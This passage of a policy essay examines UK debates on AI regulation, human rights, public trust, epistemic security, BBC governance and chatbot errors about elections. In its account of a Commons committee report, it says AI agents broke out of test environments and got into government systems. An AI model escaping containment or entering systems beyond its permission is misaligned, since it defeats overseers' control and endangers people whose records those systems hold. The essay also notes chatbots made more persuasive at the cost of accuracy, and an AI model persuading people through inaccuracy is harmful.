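Two weeks earlier, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had faced harder questions from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti told him that the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, which leaves a possible gap when private companies use AI. Narayan replied that equality law covers private bodies, particularly as employers.

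For public services that gap is narrower than it sounds, because the Act binds councils, police forces and government departments, and some private firms when they do public work. A bigger difficulty is finding out there is anything to challenge. A woman whose benefit stops after a computer flags her claim may get a letter with no mention of software. She normally has a year to bring a case under the Act, and she can't contest a method she doesn't know about. Demos's demand for transparency and redress would help her if it became law.

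The convention offered less protection than Lloyd's answer implied. At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne noted that neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to ratification but said the work was extensive. When Swayne asked whether Britain would apply the convention to all private companies, Narayan called it "still an open question". In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had already urged Britain to hurry.

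Narayan had a better argument for regulating AI harm by harm. He said regulators do better when they can name the specific risk. For example, ministers had noticed that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and were seeking powers to bring them in. This approach is quicker than writing a general AI law and less likely to burden a harmless scheduling tool. But it depends on somebody spotting each gap, often after somebody has been hurt.

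Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it. Narayan's main example was a set of legal conditions on automated decisions, and he said regulators mostly check compliance afterwards. He argued that AI is much more like the internet than like a medicine. That comparison is unlikely to reassure Curtis, because her 2023 article is about how badly democratic institutions coped with the internet.

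### Parliament asks for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with the critics. In September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, it called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Under the proposals in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance. Organisations would have to tell people when AI could significantly affect them and explain how they were using it. The committee also said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement, which is right if the human approves whatever the system recommends.

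Most of this matches Demos's February demands, but it is hard to credit Demos with it because the inquiry began in July 2025, seven months before Demos published. By October, witnesses were already telling the committee that the government's approach was "deregulatory", according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

The committee also found that the companies that build AI systems are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use them. A council that buys a faulty tool may have to answer for harm it could not have foreseen, and adopting better principles within the council would not solve that problem.

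In November a second group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recommended in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that ministers consider a digital rights framework "providing protections and remedies". This was one of five approaches, along with targeted regulation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Because it includes remedies, the framework is closer to what Demos wanted in 2026 than to the letter Curtis signed.

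The committee was mainly worried about the most capable models. It reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, and that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of such models. The AI Security Institute, as the testing body is now called, still relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. People whose records are held on a government system have a privacy interest in whether an agent can break into it, so rights and safety overlap here. But a court case after a break-in would be a poor substitute for testing the agent properly and having the power to stop its release.

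The law that ministers discussed in January 2025 had still not arrived almost two years later. Andy Burnham's government gave AI more prominence in July 2026, when Narayan was promoted and began attending Cabinet. Its reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that none had come. Three days later, after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch took up the same cause. In *Andy Burnham's Government Must Start Putting People Before AI Firms* (2026), she called for urgent action on the wider harms of AI.

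Neff and Killock, who had signed the 2025 letter with Curtis, also signed the December letter. This time they asked for an AI bill, an independent regulator and ratification of the convention, and did not mention a declaration. Demos did not sign, though organisations stay off joint letters for many reasons. But when Demos advertised for a digital policy lead in October 2026, it recommended nine of the team's recent papers to applicants, and the declaration report wasn't one of them. Most were about news, elections and public information, so the declaration may no longer be the team's main concern.

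Demos also works with the officials who are putting AI into public services. Its report *Digital Devolution* (2026), by Joe Martin and Jess Sargeant, came out of a full-day workshop with the Government Digital Service and discusses the stories ministers and officials could tell to win support for a state that is both more digital and less centralised. Working with officials gives Demos a chance to influence systems before they are built. But Demos's summary of the report does not mention digital rights, and a workshop with the people designing the systems would have been a good place to press for them.

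### Would rights bring trust?

Demos says its recommendations are meant to "rebuild trust between the citizen and the state". They could do so only if people noticed the new rights, believed they would be enforced, and thought better of government as a result. The available surveys are relevant to some of these conditions.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 72 per cent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier, and 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

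This is decent evidence that people want enforceable rules. It supports Demos's 2026 position more than it supports the 2025 letter, because the respondents chose laws and nobody asked them about a declaration. It is weaker evidence about trust. People may feel more comfortable with AI under strict rules and still think politicians are out for themselves. The respondents were also predicting their own reactions, which people do badly. A better test would copy the experiment in the Citizens' White Paper. Researchers could describe the same benefits software to two groups, tell only one about a right to an explanation and an appeal, and then ask both groups how far they trust the department.

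The Tony Blair Institute wants trust for a different reason, stated in the subtitle of its 2025 paper *What the UK Thinks About AI*: "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption". The institute and the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 3,700 adults. The most common barrier to using generative AI, named by 38 per cent, was that people did not trust what it produced. That is largely a worry about accuracy, and a declaration of rights would not make a chatbot's answers more reliable.

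The Institute also found that 56 per cent of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it every week. Using AI may build trust, but people who fear it are also less likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday also learns little about what it is like when a council uses software to assess them.

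Many people in government and industry share the Institute's reasoning. Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust, and the business committee fears that AI will not spread through the economy without trust. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Microsoft's witness called trust "absolutely critical" to adoption and said strong but proportionate regulation would help to secure it. This helps Demos up to a point, because it gives ministers who care mostly about growth a reason to protect rights.

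The argument that AI needs public trust to be adopted is weaker in public services, because the public often has no choice. People can stop using a chatbot they distrust, but someone claiming a disability benefit has to deal with whatever system the department has bought. Officials could put AI into every benefits office even if claimants didn't trust it. This matters to Demos because it wants claimants to trust the state, but anyone who wants trust only for the sake of adoption has little reason to worry about them.

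## AI, journalism and public information

Many people now choose to ask a chatbot which benefits they are entitled to, though they can't choose the software that assesses their claims. Curtis was interested in how people get public information long before chatbots could provide it, but since 2023 she has published little under her own name about generative AI and journalism. The closest is a report on the BBC that she wrote with two others.

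### People the news leaves out

Curtis sat on the panel of the Cairncross Review, which reported in February 2019. By then, much of the advertising that once paid for newspapers had moved to Google and Facebook. The review recommended codes of conduct between the platforms and publishers, and a new public institute to fund local and public-interest reporting. Ministers rejected the institute a year later, saying it might look like state interference in the press.

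Curtis worked on the same problem as a visiting fellow at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, under the title "Should the state pay for journalism?" In a 2019 article for the Financial Times, *The great ‘unnewsed’ struggle to participate fully in democracy*, she compared people who get no news with people who have no bank account, since both are cut off from something everyone else depends on. She also recalled writing a university dissertation 20 years earlier on how the internet would make society more democratic.

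Survey evidence supports her description of who is missing out. Nielsen reported in *Reckoning with multiple, diverse journalisms* (2020) that 80 per cent of British adults with internet access got news at least once a day, but the figure was much lower among young people, women, people with little formal education and those alienated from conventional politics. He also thought Britain had a varied and substantial supply of news. If so, a subsidy for publishers could keep newsrooms open without reaching the unnewsed. In the Reuters Institute's *Community first*, Nielsen says he is still struggling to find many news organisations that serve poor people well.

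### Epistemic security

Demos's main idea in this area is epistemic security, which it defined in evidence to MPs in 2026 as the security of "the processes by which reliable information is produced, distributed, acquired and assessed". Elizabeth Seger, who now helps to run Demos Digital, led a 2020 Cambridge report on the subject, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. Demos's *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), which she wrote with Hannah Perry and a third author, applies the idea to Britain and treats information as a supply chain.

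Generative AI can do damage at each stage. Suppose somebody wants people to believe that a local hospital is closing. AI can produce the story and a convincing photograph for almost nothing. A social media feed spreads them widely because people react to them. A resident then asks a chatbot about the hospital, and the chatbot repeats the story. Finally, she has to assess what she has read. If she knows how easily photographs can be faked, she may not believe the hospital's denial either.

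The 2025 paper identifies four weaknesses: the shift of communication online, the decline of news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation. Its remedies include a new analysis of the threats, clearer responsibility within government, support for domestic news and limits on political advertising. When an MP asked whether the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce had assessed the paper, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the technology department was already working on "information resilience" (Parallel Parliament, *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, 2025). After Burnham replaced Starmer, Perry again called for the taskforce to have more authority in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*. She also raised a newer concern, that people who use AI agents to find information may stop visiting shared online spaces.

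Demos has also tried to work out how bad information could turn a problem into an emergency. In September 2025 it brought together 30 experts with the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, to develop four imaginary crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one, a run on the banks. A hostile state spreads rumours about British banks for months. Thieves take small sums from real accounts, which looks like proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted people in finance add to the panic, banking apps fail under the rush of withdrawals, and one bank's request for emergency help convinces everyone that the rumours were true.

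Seger says each step has a precedent, which is a reason to prepare but doesn't make the whole sequence likely. If each of the five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the full crisis would happen about 3 per cent of the time. Her two best real examples didn't need generative AI. False rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank in 2019, and speculation spread between the 2024 Southport attack and the riots that followed because officials were slow to release information. Stronger local news, one of Seger's seven priorities, and faster official statements would help whether or not anybody used AI.

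### Tinline on misdirected anger

The misdirected anger over stagnation and inequality that Tinline describes does slower damage and doesn't require a hostile state. Populists have always tried to redirect blame, but according to *The digital-democratic doom loop*, this became much more effective after the 2008 financial crash, with the rise of social media that ranks posts by algorithm. The platforms amplify outrage, make rumours look much like news reports, and weaken the journalism that might have corrected them. This also makes technology companies more powerful, which makes it harder for the state to fix the problems people were angry about.

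Tinline wants to shift power from private companies to the public, and to build new platforms whose algorithms support deliberation. In the New Statesman article *How Starmer can escape the digital doom loop*, Tinline (2026) highlighted Starmer's focus on the design of social media, such as endless scrolling, rather than its content. Design is the better target for a government, because ministers who regulate scrolling don't have to decide which opinions are acceptable.

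His evidence is mainly historical, and it can't easily show what caused the mistrust. The crash, a decade of spending cuts and the new feeds all arrived within a few years of each other, so mistrust would have risen at about the same time whichever of them caused it. *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay* adds that commentators credited the internet with reviving democracy until about 2016, then blamed it for democracy's decline with little explanation for the change. Curtis's view shifted in the same way between her dissertation and her later writing, although she may simply have learned from what happened.

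During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested the ranking of posts directly by giving thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were. The experiment can't rule out Tinline's theory, because three months is short and everyone else kept the usual feed. But it suggests that a new algorithm by itself would achieve less than he hopes.

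### Giving the public a say over the BBC

If commercial platforms can't be relied on, a public broadcaster matters more. *Our BBC* (Padania, Perry and Curtis, 2026) proposes a way to protect the BBC from politicians. The BBC's Royal Charter, which sets out its purposes, lasts about ten years, and the current one expires at the end of 2027. Governments have used past renewals to win concessions. George Osborne, as Chancellor, made the BBC pay for free television licences for people over 75. According to Demos, the BBC's budget has fallen by 38 to 40 per cent in real terms over 15 years.

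The paper proposes making the BBC's Charter permanent and having independent commissions decide on funding and board appointments. It also proposes a standing Citizens' Panel of 100 to 120 people, chosen by lot and paid for their time. Members would serve for two years and advise on matters such as the BBC's priorities and how it divides money between regions, but would have no say over programmes. The BBC's board would have to follow the Panel's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing.

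That rule improves on the Waves trial in Camden, where councillors only had to note what residents said. A board could still give weak reasons, but people would at least know which recommendations it had rejected.

A separate citizens' assembly would meet only if somebody wanted to abolish the BBC or change its foundations. It would have three years to report to Parliament, and a second assembly, with new members, would report three years later. The change could then go ahead only with large majorities in all four of the UK's legislatures. Demos suggests two-thirds, which would let 31 of the 90 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly block a change that everyone else wanted.

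The protection is weaker than it looks because Parliament can repeal its own laws by a simple majority. From 2011 an early general election normally needed the support of two-thirds of MPs. In 2019 Boris Johnson couldn't get that many, so Parliament passed a short Act by simple majority to allow the election anyway. A government determined to break up the BBC could get around the protection in the same way. It would have to do so openly, which might put some governments off.

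It is also uncertain how much a panel of 120 would increase everyone else's trust. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation and selection by lot, and too little to the lasting groups through which people act together. Most licence-fee payers would never meet a panel member. Demos answers that the BBC could broadcast the Panel's work, though the unnewsed are the least likely to see it.

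*Our BBC* is mostly about governance, but it recommends restoring an old duty to bring the public the benefits of new communications technology, which would now include AI. Demos's later evidence to MPs, which does not carry Curtis's name, is much more detailed. It suggests that the BBC develop its own AI tools with publicly funded computing power, ask the Panel which kinds of AI to invest in, and publish a record of its AI's mistakes.

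Demos also wants the BBC to hold off licensing its archive for AI training until there are enforceable standards on how AI companies use and pay for journalism. Curtis's co-author, Sameer Padania, told Granger in *Sameer Padania on why the BBC needs radical reform* that individual deals with AI companies "might fend off the wolves for a little while". If publishers acted together, smaller ones could get a better price. But while the BBC waits, the public will be using chatbots that may be trained on poorer sources.

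Demos is more cautious than the government about countering misinformation. It opposes a proposal to give the BBC a formal duty to counter false information, because the regulator Ofcom would have to judge how well the BBC did this, and the BBC might look partisan. This is sensible, because the BBC's value in an argument about facts depends on supporters of different parties believing it.

### How much people trust chatbots, and how often they are wrong

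The best recent British figures come from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which reports a survey of 2,002 adults from December 2025. Each person answered questions about two of six topics, so about 670 people rated each topic.

| Share who trust each source at least somewhat | Elections | Public services |
|---|---|---|
| Online search | 79% | 90% |
| AI chatbots | 63% | 71% |
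| Newspapers and television | 56% | 57% |
| Social media | 27% | 32% |

These figures probably overstate the public's trust in chatbots. The sample came from an online research panel, and 93 per cent of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users were far more likely to trust the answers. The survey also grouped the BBC with every tabloid, so it doesn't contradict Demos's claim that the BBC is the country's most trusted news source.

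A chatbot could in principle suit the unnewsed very well, because it will explain the same point as often as they ask. But the people with the most to gain may not be the ones who benefit, since among regular users, graduates were more likely than others to use chatbots for practical tasks, which include looking up facts.

Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. According to Local Government Lawyer, the mistakes included the wrong election date, wrong advice about voter ID, a candidate who didn't exist and an invented expenses scandal. The ID error is understandable, because Scottish voters need photo ID for Westminster elections but not for Holyrood ones. BBC Wales ran a similar test of five chatbots before the Welsh election. According to CARE (2026), a Christian charity, all five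 explained the new voting system correctly, though some made other mistakes, and all eventually recommended a party.

A larger American study of seven chatbots found that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote in the 2026 midterms were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter (Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026)). About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the researchers said results were similar on the ordinary website.

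Other tests produce much higher figures. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that in 3,000 AI-written voter guides, chatbots got basic facts wrong up to 48 per cent of the time. The rating company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of its tests in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok had described an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real. Both organisations deliberately ask about false stories already in circulation, so their results don't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

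For questions about how to vote, the 5.9 per cent figure is more useful. If 100,000 people each asked one, about 5,900 would get an answer that could mislead them. Most might still vote, because they would get the right information from a polling card or a neighbour. But one of Claude's mistakes was to give a registration deadline that was too late, which could stop someone from voting. Election officials publish the correct dates, so the companies have little excuse for getting them wrong.

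### Did AI change elections, and would better information build trust?

CETaS, later Demos's partner on the crisis scenarios, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election. It found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the result, although many people had expected deepfakes to distort that year's elections. Labour won by ten points, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The finding still supports critics such as the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, which told MPs that the evidence does not justify the level of alarm about misinformation.

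Ordinary use of chatbots doesn't seem to have left voters worse informed. The AI Security Institute found that 13 per cent of eligible voters used one for information relevant to their vote in 2024. In its randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. The trials covered policy questions, which chatbots may answer better than questions about local deadlines.

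Neither finding is a reason to relax, because today's models are far more capable than those of 2024. In a later experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, conversations with chatbots shifted political opinions, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A trusted assistant that argues for one side seems a more serious threat than a fake photograph, and labels on AI-generated images would not reduce that threat.

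There is also a good case that the economy explains mistrust better than information does. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that people and places hit hardest by Britain's spending cuts after 2010 became more likely to support the anti-EU party UKIP, and the effect was large enough to have decided the Brexit referendum. Tinline would agree in part, since his loop begins with economic anger, but he would disagree about why people direct that anger at democracy.

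Research on the spread of mobile internet suggests both sides are partly right. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya compared places in 116 countries as 3G arrived and found that approval of governments fell. This seems to support Tinline in part. But one reason for the fall was that people with internet access found out about real corruption, so accurate information can also lower trust when a government deserves less of it.

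The same would be true in Britain. A reliable news service would report that hospital waiting lists are long and that some ministers have broken their promises, and many people would trust the government less as a result. Demos is therefore more convincing when it argues that good information helps people decide whom to blame than when it expects information to rebuild trust, which would require shorter waiting lists.
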